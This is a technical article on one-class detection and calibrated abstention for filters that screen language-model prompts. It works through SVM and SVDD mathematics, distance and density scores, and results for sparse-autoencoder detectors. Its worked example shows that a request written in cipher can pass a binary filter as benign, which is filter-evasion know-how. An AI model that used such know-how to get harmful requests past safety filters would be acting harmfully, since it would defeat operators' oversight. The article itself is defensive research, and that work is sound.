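# One-class detection of harmful inputs, with calibrated abstention for inputs that match neither the harmful nor the benign class

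## Why a safety filter may need a third answer

A safety filter screens the text going into or coming out of a language model and blocks what the operator does not want to allow. It is usually a classifier with two possible answers, benign and harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a recent filter for prompts, describes two ways such a system can fail. It may block so many ordinary prompts that nobody wants to use it, or it may avoid false alarms by letting harmful requests through, and so protect very little.

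One-class detection is an alternative to the two-way classifier. A one-class detector is fitted to examples of only one class, and it accepts inputs that resemble those examples and rejects the rest. An operator can fit one detector to benign inputs and another to harmful inputs. If an input resembles neither class, or both, the system can abstain, which means it gives no verdict and sends the input to a fallback, such as a stronger model or a person.

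Current practice leaves little room for that third answer. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a filter that predicts several properties of a prompt, including the category of harm and the strategy of any jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards), then combines them into one verdict using fixed rules. The benchmarks for such filters are also binary. Evaluators convert other kinds of judgment from rival models to the benchmark's labels before scoring them, so "cannot tell" would be scored as one of the two.

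### A boundary labels the whole space

A filter first turns each prompt into a list of numbers, its features, which represent the prompt as a point in a feature space. Often the features are the coordinates of an embedding, a vector that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. As Loog (2017) explains in *Supervised Classification*, a classifier splits the feature space into two sets, one for each label, separated by a decision boundary. The split covers the whole space, including regions that contain no training examples.

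Tax (2001), in *One-class classification*, illustrates the consequence with fruit. He plots apples and pears by two measurements and draws a line that separates them without error. He then adds an odd apple far from all the other fruit. It falls on the pear side of the line, so the classifier labels it a pear. A one-class detector would reject the odd apple because it lies outside a closed curve drawn around the training fruit.

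The same thing happens in a prompt filter small enough to work out by hand. Suppose it has two features. The first, x₁, scores a prompt for dangerous vocabulary, and averages −2 for the benign training prompts and 2 for the harmful ones. The second, x₂, counts words written in a cipher. It is zero throughout the training data, so it gets no weight. Logistic regression, a classical model for this task, assumes that the logarithm of the odds of harm is a weighted sum of the features. With a weight of 2 on x₁ and no offset, the probability of harm is

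P(harmful | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x₁)).

| Prompt | x₁ | x₂ | P(harmful) | Verdict | Similar training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical benign prompt | −2 | 0 | 0.02 | benign | many |
| Typical harmful prompt | 2 | 0 | 0.98 | harmful | many |
| Borderline prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | could go either way | some, from both classes |
| Request in cipher | −2 | 50 | 0.02 | benign | none |
| Long string of extreme vocabulary | 10 | 0 | above 0.999999 | harmful | none |

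The filter gives the request in cipher the same verdict, with the same probability, as an everyday benign prompt. No training example supports that verdict. The filter still produces one because its decision boundary divides the whole input space, including regions with no training data.

### Regions in place of a boundary

A one-class detector tries to recover the support of its class, meaning the region of feature space where the class's probability lies. For the benign prompts of a cooking assistant, the support would take in questions about recipes and substitutions, and ciphered text would lie outside it. In practice estimators aim for a region that holds most of the class. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, put the aim as follows. Given data from a distribution P, find a simple region S such that a new point from P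 falls outside it with a probability no greater than a value ν chosen in advance:

P(x ∉ S) ≤ ν.

The one-class support vector machine is one of several ways to fit a region around a class of inputs. If its parameter ν is 0.05, the region should hold at least 95% of new inputs from the class.

The acceptance region is the set of inputs that a fitted detector accepts at its chosen threshold. For example, a detector might accept any prompt whose distance to the nearest training example is below 0.3. Those prompts make up its acceptance region, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 would shrink it.

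Tax describes one-class classification as accepting as many objects of the target class as possible while keeping the chance of accepting outliers low. The first goal is easier to check, because held-out examples of the target class show how often the detector wrongly rejects members of that class. Measuring how often it accepts outliers requires examples of outliers, which may not be available.

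### Error rates, with harmful as the positive class

Harmful is the positive class throughout, so a "positive" is an input that the filter flags. A made-up test illustrates the error rates of a filter that can abstain. Its operator runs 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts. The filter labels 900 of the harmful prompts harmful and 40 benign, and abstains on 60. It labels 10 of the benign prompts harmful and 950 benign, and abstains on 40.

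| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR) | share of harmful inputs given the verdict "harmful" | 90% |
| Miss rate | share of harmful inputs given the verdict "benign" | 4% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | share of benign inputs given the verdict "harmful" | 1% |
| Abstain rate | share of inputs given no verdict, class by class | 6% of harmful, 4% of benign |

For a filter without a third answer, the true-positive rate and the miss rate add up to 100%. They can add up to less if the filter can abstain, because it may abstain on some harmful inputs. Readers of a report that gives only one of the rates then can't work out the other.

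All these figures describe the filter at one operating point, a fixed choice of thresholds. Operators usually choose it by capping an error rate. To keep the FPR to 1%, for example, they would pick a threshold that at most 10 of 1,000 benign test prompts exceed. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful input gets a higher harm score than a randomly drawn benign one, with ties counting half. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. But a filter runs at one operating point, and two filters with the same AUROC can perform very differently at 1% FPR.

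Papers differ on which class is positive, and the difference is easy to overlook because they use the same abbreviations. Much of the relevant research concerns out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. A standard measure there is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate ("FPR at 95% TPR"). *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety filter on this kind of detection and treats harmful prompts as positive, so its measure is the share of safe prompts that the filter flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) likewise treats out-of-distribution inputs as positive. Other papers commonly treat the familiar, in-distribution inputs as positive, including *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution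 Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *In or Out?* (2023). Their measure is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

Suppose the familiar inputs are benign prompts, the unfamiliar ones are harmful, and a paper reports a false-positive rate of 20% at a true-positive rate of 95%. If harmful is the positive class, the filter flags 20% of the safe prompts and misses 5% of the harmful ones. If benign is the positive class, it misses 20% of the harmful prompts and flags 5% of the safe ones. An operator would therefore want to know which class the paper treats as positive. The AUROC is the same either way, as long as the score's sign is reversed when the classes are swapped.

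### Two reasons to abstain

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can decline to predict and distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection.

Ambiguity rejection concerns regions where the model cannot recover the correct relation between features and label. One possible reason is that the classes overlap. A worried parent and someone planning harm may use identical words to ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Hendrickx and colleagues suggest reading such overlap as a sign that some features are missing, which in this example would be the purpose of the request. Ambiguity can also arise because the model is too simple, such as one that fits a straight boundary to classes divided by a curve. A richer model may then help, but it needs more computation and data.

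A classifier with novelty rejection abstains on inputs that are very different from anything in its training set. Such inputs occur because no training set covers every situation and the mix of inputs drifts over time. Some are accidents, such as the output of a broken sensor. People also construct inputs to mislead a classifier, and these probably matter most for a safety filter.

New prompts and ambiguous prompts need different remedies. If a new kind of prompt turns up often, the operator can collect and label examples until it is no longer new. Labelling more copies of the household-chemicals question would only confirm that people ask it for both harmful and benign reasons.

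*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström et al., 2025) makes the same distinction in conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of plausible labels. It treats an empty set as a novelty rejection and a set holding both labels as an ambiguity rejection. A filter with two one-class detectors can similarly treat an input as novel if both reject it and as ambiguous if both accept it.

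### Why confidence misses the novel inputs

A two-way classifier that abstains whenever its confidence is low can still give confident verdicts on inputs that match neither class. In the worked example, the operator could require the larger of the two class probabilities to be at least 0.9. The classifier would then correctly abstain on the borderline prompt, at 0.50. But it would still pass the request in cipher as benign with 98% confidence, and it would give the string of extreme vocabulary the most confident verdict in the table.

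A better-trained classifier would not necessarily fix this. Its confidence estimates P(Y | X), the probability of a label given the input, and as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, that contains no information about P(X), which is how common such an input is in the first place. Bayes' rule makes the gap visible. Let π be the overall share of harmful inputs:

P(harmful | x) = π p(x | harmful) / [π p(x | harmful) + (1 − π) p(x | benign)].

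If an input is a million times rarer in both classes than a typical one, both densities shrink by the same factor, which cancels and leaves the probability unchanged. The probability only compares the two classes, assuming that the input belongs to one of them. Confidence drops near the boundary, where the two classes are about equally likely, so low confidence indicates an ambiguous input. But an input that belongs to neither class can still be much closer to one than to the other, so it can get a confident prediction.

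In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove a theorem to this effect for neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) on each. An input moved outwards in almost any direction eventually stays inside one region. There the gaps between the class scores keep growing, and under a mild condition the confidence in some class approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues conclude that rejecting low-confidence predictions cannot catch these inputs.

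The theorem requires an unbounded space, but many systems scale their text embeddings to a fixed length, so inputs cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. The theorem also applies only to certain types of network. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distances to the training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. A filter of that type would abstain on a distant input, but an operator could not tell from its output alone whether the input was distant or borderline.

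Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that tell cats from dogs. If a picture of an airplane happens to have some of those features, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence, even though an airplane looks nothing like either animal, because the training task didn't reward learning that difference. The request in cipher is a similar case, since the classifier gave no weight to the feature that sets it apart.

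Adding a third class for "anything else", which Li and colleagues accept as the most natural fix, works only if its training examples resemble the odd inputs that later arrive, and often each new one is odd in its own way. They also object to modelling the familiar data directly, which bears on one-class detectors. How likely an input is to come from elsewhere depends on both how rare it is among the familiar examples and how common it is elsewhere. This seems right, and it limits what a rejection can mean. A prompt rejected by a benign-side detector is unusual for benign traffic but not necessarily harmful, so the rejection is easier to defend as a reason to look again than as a final decision.

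### What happens to an abstained input

When the filter abstains, a person or another system still has to decide whether to block the input. The simplest fallback is to block every abstained input, which treats abstention as a "harmful" answer. In the made-up test above, this would block 50 of the 1,000 benign prompts (10 false positives and 40 abstentions), so users would experience a 5% FPR instead of the filter's own 1%. Letting every abstained input pass treats abstention as a "benign" answer. In the same test, 100 of the 1,000 harmful prompts would get through, a 10% miss rate instead of the filter's own 4%.

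The operator can instead send the input to a stronger model, but this takes time and computation, and the model may have been trained on data with the same gaps. A person can also review the input. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe this approach for medical diagnosis, where a classifier handles the easy cases so that people can focus on the difficult ones. This saves work only if few cases are difficult. A system can reach almost any accuracy on the inputs it classifies by abstaining on nearly all the others, so its error rates mean little without its abstention rate.

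## How a one-class detector learns the region a class occupies

A one-class detector scores each input and compares the score with a threshold. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the score. The examples below fit the detector to benign prompts, but the same mathematics applies to harmful ones.

### The one-class support vector machine

Platt and colleagues start with n training examples x₁, …, xₙ from one class and a function φ that maps each of them into a new space, usually a much larger one. In that space they look for a plane that separates the examples from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero, and lies as far from the origin as possible. A few examples may end up on the wrong side, at a cost. The optimisation problem is:

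minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ over w, ξ and ρ,

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The vector w is perpendicular to the plane, and the plane's distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖. The slack variable ξᵢ measures how far example i falls short of the plane, and is zero if it does not fall short. The parameter ν lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller ν penalizes each shortfall more heavily. The detector accepts a new input x if w·φ(x) ≥ ρ.

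The computation never needs φ itself, only inner products between mapped points. A kernel function k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y) supplies these directly. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. This also explains why the origin is a sensible thing to separate the data from. An input far from every training example has an inner product near zero with each of them, so it lands on the origin's side of the plane.

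To solve the problem, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each of the first constraints and βᵢ ≥ 0 to each of the second, and set the derivatives of the resulting Lagrangian to zero. This gives three conditions:

w = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ), Σᵢ αᵢ = 1, and αᵢ = 1/(νn) − βᵢ.

Because βᵢ can't be negative, each weight αᵢ lies between 0 and 1/(νn). Substituting the conditions back leaves a problem in the weights alone:

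minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

Platt and colleagues solve it by adjusting two weights at a time. The decision rule becomes: accept x if

Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ.

The left-hand side is a weighted average of the new input's similarity to the training examples. Many of the weights are typically zero. The examples with non-zero weights are the support vectors, and the operator can discard the rest after fitting. Any support vector whose weight is below the cap lies on the boundary, so ρ equals its score.

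### What ν guarantees

If the solution has a nonzero ρ, ν is an upper bound on the fraction of training examples that fall outside the region and a lower bound on the fraction that are support vectors. This result is called the ν-property.

Suppose an operator fits the detector to 1,000 benign prompts with ν = 0.05. Then νn = 50, and no weight can exceed 1/50 = 0.02.

| Position of a training prompt | Slack | Weight | Number of prompts |
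|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | 0 | 0 | at most 950 |
| On the boundary | 0 | from 0 to 0.02 | enough to bring the total weight to 1 |
| Outside the region | above 0 | exactly 0.02 | at most 50 |

A training prompt outside the region has positive slack, which forces its βᵢ to zero and its weight up to the cap of 0.02. The weights sum to 1, so the detector can reject at most 50 training prompts. Since no weight exceeds 0.02, at least 50 prompts must have non-zero weights. If 47 prompts fall outside, for example, they have a combined weight of 0.94, and at least three prompts on the boundary must share the remaining 0.06.

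Platt and colleagues also show that both fractions approach ν as the training set grows. They assume that the kernel is analytic and not constant, and that the examples are drawn independently from a distribution in which no single point has positive probability.

The rejection rate on new prompts can still be very different from ν, because the ν-property concerns the training examples, which the detector used to place its boundary. The aim quoted earlier was for new inputs, and in the journal version Platt and colleagues state it as the probability of falling outside being equal to the chosen value.

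In an extreme case, the Gaussian kernel is so narrow that every training prompt has a similarity of 1 to itself and practically 0 to all the others. The solution then gives every training prompt a weight of 0.001, and each one scores 0.001, which equals ρ. All 1,000 prompts are support vectors and none falls outside, so the ν-property holds. But a new prompt scores close to zero unless it is almost identical to a training prompt, so the detector rejects nearly all new prompts even though ν is 0.05.

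Real detectors are less extreme, but the same effect raises the rejection rate on new prompts above the training rate when the region fits the training examples too closely. A change in what users ask would raise the rejection rate further. Operators therefore usually set the final threshold on held-out examples.

### The smallest enclosing sphere

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, use a sphere instead of a plane. Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the centre a and radius R of the smallest sphere that contains most of the mapped training examples:

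minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The parameter C is the price of leaving an example outside. The centre turns out to be a weighted average of the mapped examples, with weights that solve

maximise Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

The one-class support vector machine solves the same problem without the first sum. If k(x, x) has the same value for every input, as it does for the Gaussian kernel, that sum is a constant and drops out. With C = 1/(νn), the two methods then find the same weights and accept the same inputs. In this case the mapped points all lie on the surface of one sphere, and cutting that surface with a plane or with a smaller sphere produces the same kind of cap. The same holds for text embeddings scaled to length 1, with the ordinary inner product as the kernel.

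The methods differ when k(x, x) varies. On unscaled features with an ordinary inner product, SVDD accepts a ball, while the one-class support vector machine accepts everything on one side of a plane. That side includes points arbitrarily far from any training example, so the detector would make the same mistake as the two-way classifier did with the odd apple.

In the example with 1,000 prompts, the useful values of C run from 0.001 to 1, and ν = 0.05 corresponds to C = 0.02. Chang, Lee and Lin prove in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description* that below the lower limit the best radius is exactly zero, so the detector rejects every input that does not coincide with the mean of the mapped training examples. The usual weight problem has no solution below that limit, because 1,000 weights that are each less than 0.001 cannot add up to 1. Users of their software had run into this problem.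 Above C = 1, every value gives the same sphere, which encloses the whole training set.

Chang and colleagues also show that the weights do not always determine the radius. If exactly 50 prompts have the full weight of 0.02 and the rest have zero weight, any radius that separates the two groups is optimal. Their software then uses the midpoint of the possible values of R². An operator who sets the threshold on held-out data can ignore this ambiguity.

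### Kernel width

The Gaussian kernel's width controls how much the region's boundary can bend. Tax describes the solutions as ranging from a Parzen density estimate to the original sphere. A Parzen estimate places an identical bump on every training example and averages them, as in the extreme case above, where each prompt had its own separate region.

At the other extreme σ is much larger than any distance between training examples. The kernel is then approximately

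k(x, y) ≈ 1 − ‖x − y‖² / 2σ².

Substituting this into the weight problem gives the SVDD problem on the original features, so the region is a ball. Suppose a cooking assistant receives prompts in English and Japanese, and the two languages form separate clusters in feature space. With a wide kernel, one ball covers both clusters and the empty space between them. An intermediate width can produce a separate region around each cluster.

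Held-out benign prompts reveal a kernel that is too narrow, because the detector rejects many of them. They are much less useful for detecting one that is too wide. The single ball might accept 95% of new benign prompts, as intended, and still accept a harmful prompt that falls in the gap. To choose between widths that accept the same share of benign prompts, the operator needs examples from outside the class or some measure of the region's size.

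### Scores based on distance and density

Several other scores can replace the weighted similarity. They are usually anomaly scores, which increase as an input becomes less typical, so the detector rejects inputs above the threshold.

| Score | What the operator stores | What the detector computes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | support vectors, their weights, ρ | weighted similarity to the support vectors | the kernel width suits the data |
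| Mahalanobis distance | mean and inverse covariance matrix | distance from the mean, relative to the spread in each direction | the class forms one elliptical cloud |
| k-th nearest neighbour | all training examples | distance to the k-th closest example | a given distance means the same everywhere |
| Gaussian mixture | a weight, mean and covariance matrix per component | negative log of the estimated density | the class forms a known number of elliptical clouds |
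| Deep SVDD | a neural network's weights and a centre | squared distance from the network's output to the centre | training preserves the differences that matter |

The Mahalanobis distance is the square root of (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where μ is the mean of the training examples and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose prompt length has a standard deviation of 10 words and another, uncorrelated feature has a standard deviation of 1. A deviation of 5 from the mean gives a distance of 0.5 if it is in prompt length alone and 5 if it is in the other feature alone. Like the wide kernel, this score would put the English and Japanese prompts inside one ellipse and treat the gap between them as typical.

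A Gaussian mixture can give each language its own ellipse. It estimates the density as p(x) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ), where each N is a normal distribution and the weights πⱼ sum to 1. The operator has to choose the number of components, and each extra component adds another covariance matrix to estimate.

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the region's shape, but it handles uneven density poorly. If common recipe questions lie about 0.1 apart and questions about rare techniques lie about 0.5 apart, a threshold of 0.3 accepts new recipe questions but rejects new questions about rare techniques, although both are benign. The choice of k also matters when some training prompts are mislabelled. With k = 1, a single harmful prompt labelled as benign can make the detector accept similar prompts, whereas with k = 10 it would take ten such prompts.

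In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) replace the fixed mapping φ of SVDD with a neural network and train its weights W, testing the result mainly on images. *Unsupervised Deep One-Class Classification with Adaptive Threshold based on Training Dynamics* (2023) describes two versions of this method, which is called Deep SVDD. The soft-boundary version keeps a radius and a parameter ν that balances the size of the sphere against the number of examples outside it. The simpler version assumes that most training data are normal and minimises the average squared distance ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² between the mapped examples and a centre c.

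When the mapping is trainable, the network can reach a loss of zero by sending every input to c, which gives every input the same score. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls preventing this collapse a recurring question for such methods. *One-Class Classification: A Survey* (Perera, Oza and Patel, 2021) lists two precautions that Ruff and colleagues recommend. One is to leave out bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, because a final layer with a bias equal to c and all other weights at zero would output c for any input. The other is to avoid activation functions with bounded outputs, because a unit stuck at its limit also behaves like a constant.

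According to *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026), Deep SVDD and its variants set the centre c to the average output of the untrained network and the radius to a quantile of the distances from c. The network learns neither value, so the resulting sphere may be some way from the best one.

### High dimensions and the choice of features

All these scores get worse when they add up many features unrelated to what makes an input unusual. Suppose a benign class has d independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance of a benign prompt from the centre averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). Shifting one feature of an otherwise typical prompt by 3 adds 9 to its expected squared distance. With four features, the standard deviation is 2.8, so the prompt stands out clearly, but with 4,096 features it is about 90, and an extra 9 is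 hard to distinguish from normal variation.

Density estimates are also hard to fit when there are many features. A covariance matrix for 4,096 features has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the operator cannot invert it without more than 4,096 training examples or some additional assumption. But the features of real text are strongly correlated, so prompts may vary in far fewer than 4,096 directions.

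The operator can reduce the problem by choosing suitable features. Sentence embeddings are the simplest option, since a separate model can compute them from the text alone, before the language model runs. They represent a prompt's meaning, which is often just its topic. They therefore help detect requests on topics that benign users never raise, but probably not harmful requests on ordinary topics.

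Hidden states are the vectors that the screened language model computes while it processes text. They may contain information that an outside embedding lacks about how the model interprets a request. To use them, the operator needs access to the model's internals, must choose a layer and a position in the text, and must refit the detector whenever the model changes.

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that turns a hidden state into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and a decoder that rebuilds the hidden state from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation, which keeps most features at zero. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which motivates this design, a language model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space and each input as a combination of a few concepts. *Local Sparsity Enables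 Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoders that, for some models, turn 4,096 coordinates into 16,384 features, with about 100 active per input.

Chen and colleagues argue that more features do not make the dimension problem worse, because inputs that are close together mostly activate the same features, a property they call local sparsity. To measure it, they group safe inputs into clusters and count how many directions account for 90% of the variance. For LLaMA3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the count is 72 for the safe data as a whole, but only 22 for the typical cluster when restricted to the features most often active in it.

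### FreqMask-KM

FreqMask-KM is the simpler of two detectors that Chen and colleagues build on this idea. They fit it to safe data only:

1. Run the safe inputs through the language model, take the hidden state at one layer, and encode it with the sparse autoencoder. Each input i becomes a feature vector zᵢ.
2. Group the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves the centres until the assignments settle. The models here have between 50 and 200 clusters.
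3. Count how often each feature is active across all the safe inputs, and keep the k most frequent. These form a mask m that applies to every cluster.
4. Encode a new input as z and find the nearest cluster centre μ, using all the features.
5. Add up the absolute differences between z and μ over the features in the mask. If the total exceeds a threshold, label the input unsafe.

Suppose there are five features and the mask keeps the first three. The nearest centre is (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the new input is (2, 0, 3, 5, 0). The score is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. The fourth feature differs the most, but it adds nothing because the mask drops it.

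The mask excludes features that almost never fire on safe data, so an input that activates one of them strongly gets no direct penalty, which is odd for a detector of unfamiliar inputs. The method can detect harmful inputs only if they also have unusual values among the common features.

Chen and colleagues record the hidden state at the last token of the model's own response. A filter built this way can therefore block a response before the user sees it, but can't save the compute used to generate it. That hidden state may also reflect whether the model refused, as well as what the user asked.

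### Results on six language models

For each model, Chen and colleagues assemble about 206,000 safe examples from general-capability data, instruction-following data and the safe parts of safety benchmarks. The unsafe test data come from BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (toxic and hateful language) and HarmBench (adversarial attacks produced by eight algorithms). The table gives averages over these three sources. The supervised probe is a linear classifier trained on both safe and unsafe labelled examples.

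| Model | FreqMask-KM AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC | Probe AUROC | FreqMask-KM TPR at 5% FPR | Mahalanobis TPR at 5% FPR | Probe TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.982 | 28.7% | 26.4% | 87.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.993 | 67.5% | 45.8% | 96.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.972 | 45.7% | 40.9% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.993 | 42.9% | 45.8% | 95.7% |
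| GPT-oss-20B | 0.900 | 0.843 | 0.990 | 53.5% | 42.1% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.983 | 26.4% | 64.1% | 94.2% |

By AUROC, FreqMask-KM beats Mahalanobis distance on five of the six models, though on Qwen3-8B the margin is only 0.001. At 5% FPR, both methods catch about 44% of unsafe inputs on average across the six models, compared with 93% for the probe. AUROC can therefore be misleading here. FreqMask-KM reaches its highest AUROC on LLaMA3-8B, 0.937, which is only 0.035 below the probe's. But on that model, with 1,000 unsafe inputs and 50 false alarms among 1,000 safe inputs, FreqMask-KM would miss 543 of the unsafe inputs and the probe would miss 95.

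Chen and colleagues treat the probe as an upper bound on performance because it has labels for the unsafe data. They regard the gap between the probe and the one-class detectors as the performance lost by not having to know the harmful distribution in advance. This is fair, but the loss at a usable operating point is much larger than the difference in AUROC suggests. A new kind of attack would probably reduce the probe's performance more than that of the one-class detectors, but these figures do not measure by how much.

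Older methods give mixed results on the same data. The one-class support vector machine catches 69.4% of unsafe inputs on Ministral-8B, more than any other unsupervised method, but only 18.5% on LLaMA3-8B. Deep SVDD does about as well as chance, catching an average of 6% at a 5% FPR. Its AUROC is below 0.5 on three of the models, meaning it tends to place unsafe inputs closer to the centre than safe ones.

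The evidence that local sparsity is the explanation is weaker than the evidence that one-class detection works. In favour of local sparsity, replacing raw hidden states with sparse features raises one clustering method's average AUROC on the five larger models from 0.692 to 0.806. The mask also raises FreqMask-KM's AUROC by 0.119 and 0.090 on the two largest models, though it changes it by less than 0.015 in either direction on the other four. But a Gaussian mixture on raw hidden states averages 0.903 on the five larger models, practically the same as FreqMask-KM at 0.904. Giving each cluster a mask of its own most frequent features, which seems the most direct way to use local sparsity, lowers the average to 0.790.

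The second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, does better at a low false positive rate. For each cluster, it learns a mask and a small adjustment to the sparse autoencoder, then scores an input by how badly the adjusted autoencoder reconstructs the input's hidden state. At a 5% false positive rate, it catches 57% of unsafe inputs on average, compared with 56% for the Gaussian mixture, which doesn't use a sparse autoencoder.

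Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much safe data FreqMask-KM needs. One of its conditions, which ensures that the sample identifies the right mask, is

n ≥ (8/γ²) log(4d/δ),

where d is the number of sparse features, δ the allowed probability of failure, and γ the gap in frequency between the last feature inside the mask and the first one outside. Since d appears only inside a logarithm, doubling the number of features hardly matters. The gap matters a great deal. With d = 16,384, δ = 0.05 and all 206,000 safe examples, the condition requires γ to be at least 2.3 percentage points, which is a lot to ask of two neighbours in a ranking of thousands of features. Confusing two features that are almost equally common may do little harm in practice, so the detector could work well even where the theorem does not apply. The theorem also covers only the estimation of the safe region.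 Whether harmful inputs fall outside it is a separate question, as Chen and colleagues point out.

### Adding a small labelled sample

In another test, Chen and colleagues add benign inputs from two datasets that were not in the training data: HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions, and the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an assistant. FreqMask-KM's AUROC then ranges from 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models. On three models it is below 0.5, which means unsafe inputs tend to look more typical than the benign ones. The different test set rules out an exact comparison with the table above, but the detector clearly performs poorly when benign inputs are unfamiliar.

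The remedy leaves the detector unchanged and uses a small labelled sample to rescale its scores in each cluster. An input in cluster c with score s gets the new score a·s + b, where a and b depend on c. A logistic function then converts the new score into a probability that the input is unsafe.

Rescaling by cluster helps because the same score means different things in different clusters. On LLaMA3-8B, Chen and colleagues use a threshold that flags 5% of safe inputs overall. Of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe inputs, 71 have no safe inputs flagged and 7 have more than half flagged. Unsafe inputs and unfamiliar benign inputs also concentrate in different clusters. Depending on the model, half of the unsafe inputs fall in 2 to 9 clusters, and half of the unfamiliar benign inputs fall in 1 to 3. These two sets of clusters do not overlap on any of the six models.

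Suppose a benign HellaSwag question scores 8 in one cluster and a harmful request scores 5 in another, so the original detector ranks the question as more suspicious. If we use the labelled sample to set an offset for each cluster, and subtract 9 in the first and 3 in the second, the question scores −1 and the harmful request scores 2. The harmful request now correctly ranks higher. Subtracting the same number in every cluster would leave the ranking unchanged.

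After this step, FreqMask-KM reaches an AUROC of 0.962 to 0.986 across the six models, and LearnedMask-LoRA reaches 0.976 to 0.990. The supervised probe reaches 0.953 to 0.981 on the same test. Chen and colleagues report that the false-positive rate on benign inputs falls from 12–92% to at most 4.1%.

The labelled sample contains 1% of the unsafe inputs, 1% of the unfamiliar benign inputs and half of the familiar safe inputs. Even 1% can be a lot of labels, since a single cluster on LLaMA3-8B contains 60,372 unsafe inputs, about 600 of which would be in the sample. The sample also comes from the same sources as the test data. The detector can learn from labelled HellaSwag questions that their cluster is harmless, but an operator can't infer from this how it would treat benign prompts from a third unfamiliar source.

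## What a detector fitted only to benign inputs can and cannot tell

An operator can use a benign-side detector as a complete safety filter by treating every input it rejects as harmful. Ganguly and colleagues do this with T3, the filter they present in *Trust The Typical* (ICLR 2026). They fit it to about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones, and report far fewer false alarms than specialised safety classifiers produce.

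### How T3 scores a prompt

*Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to find unusual and synthetic images. The method reduces each prompt's embedding, which has about a thousand coordinates, to four numbers that describe the prompt's neighbourhood, and fits a region to those numbers.

1. Three text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn the prompt into an embedding of length 1.
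2. For each encoder, T3 computes four features by comparing the prompt with m safe reference prompts and with the rest of a test batch of n prompts. Three encoders give 12 features in total.
3. A one-class support vector machine or a Gaussian mixture turns the 12 features into an anomaly score. Ganguly and colleagues fit it to the features of safe prompts, which they obtain by splitting the safe set in two and comparing one half with the other.
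4. T3 flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

The features rely on a ball around each point whose radius is the distance to the point's k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. That set is the reference prompts for a reference prompt and the batch for a new prompt.

| Feature | Definition | Depends on the batch? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the new prompt lies in the ball of at least one reference prompt, otherwise 0 | no |
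| Density | number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by km | no |
| Recall | share of reference prompts that lie in the new prompt's ball | yes |
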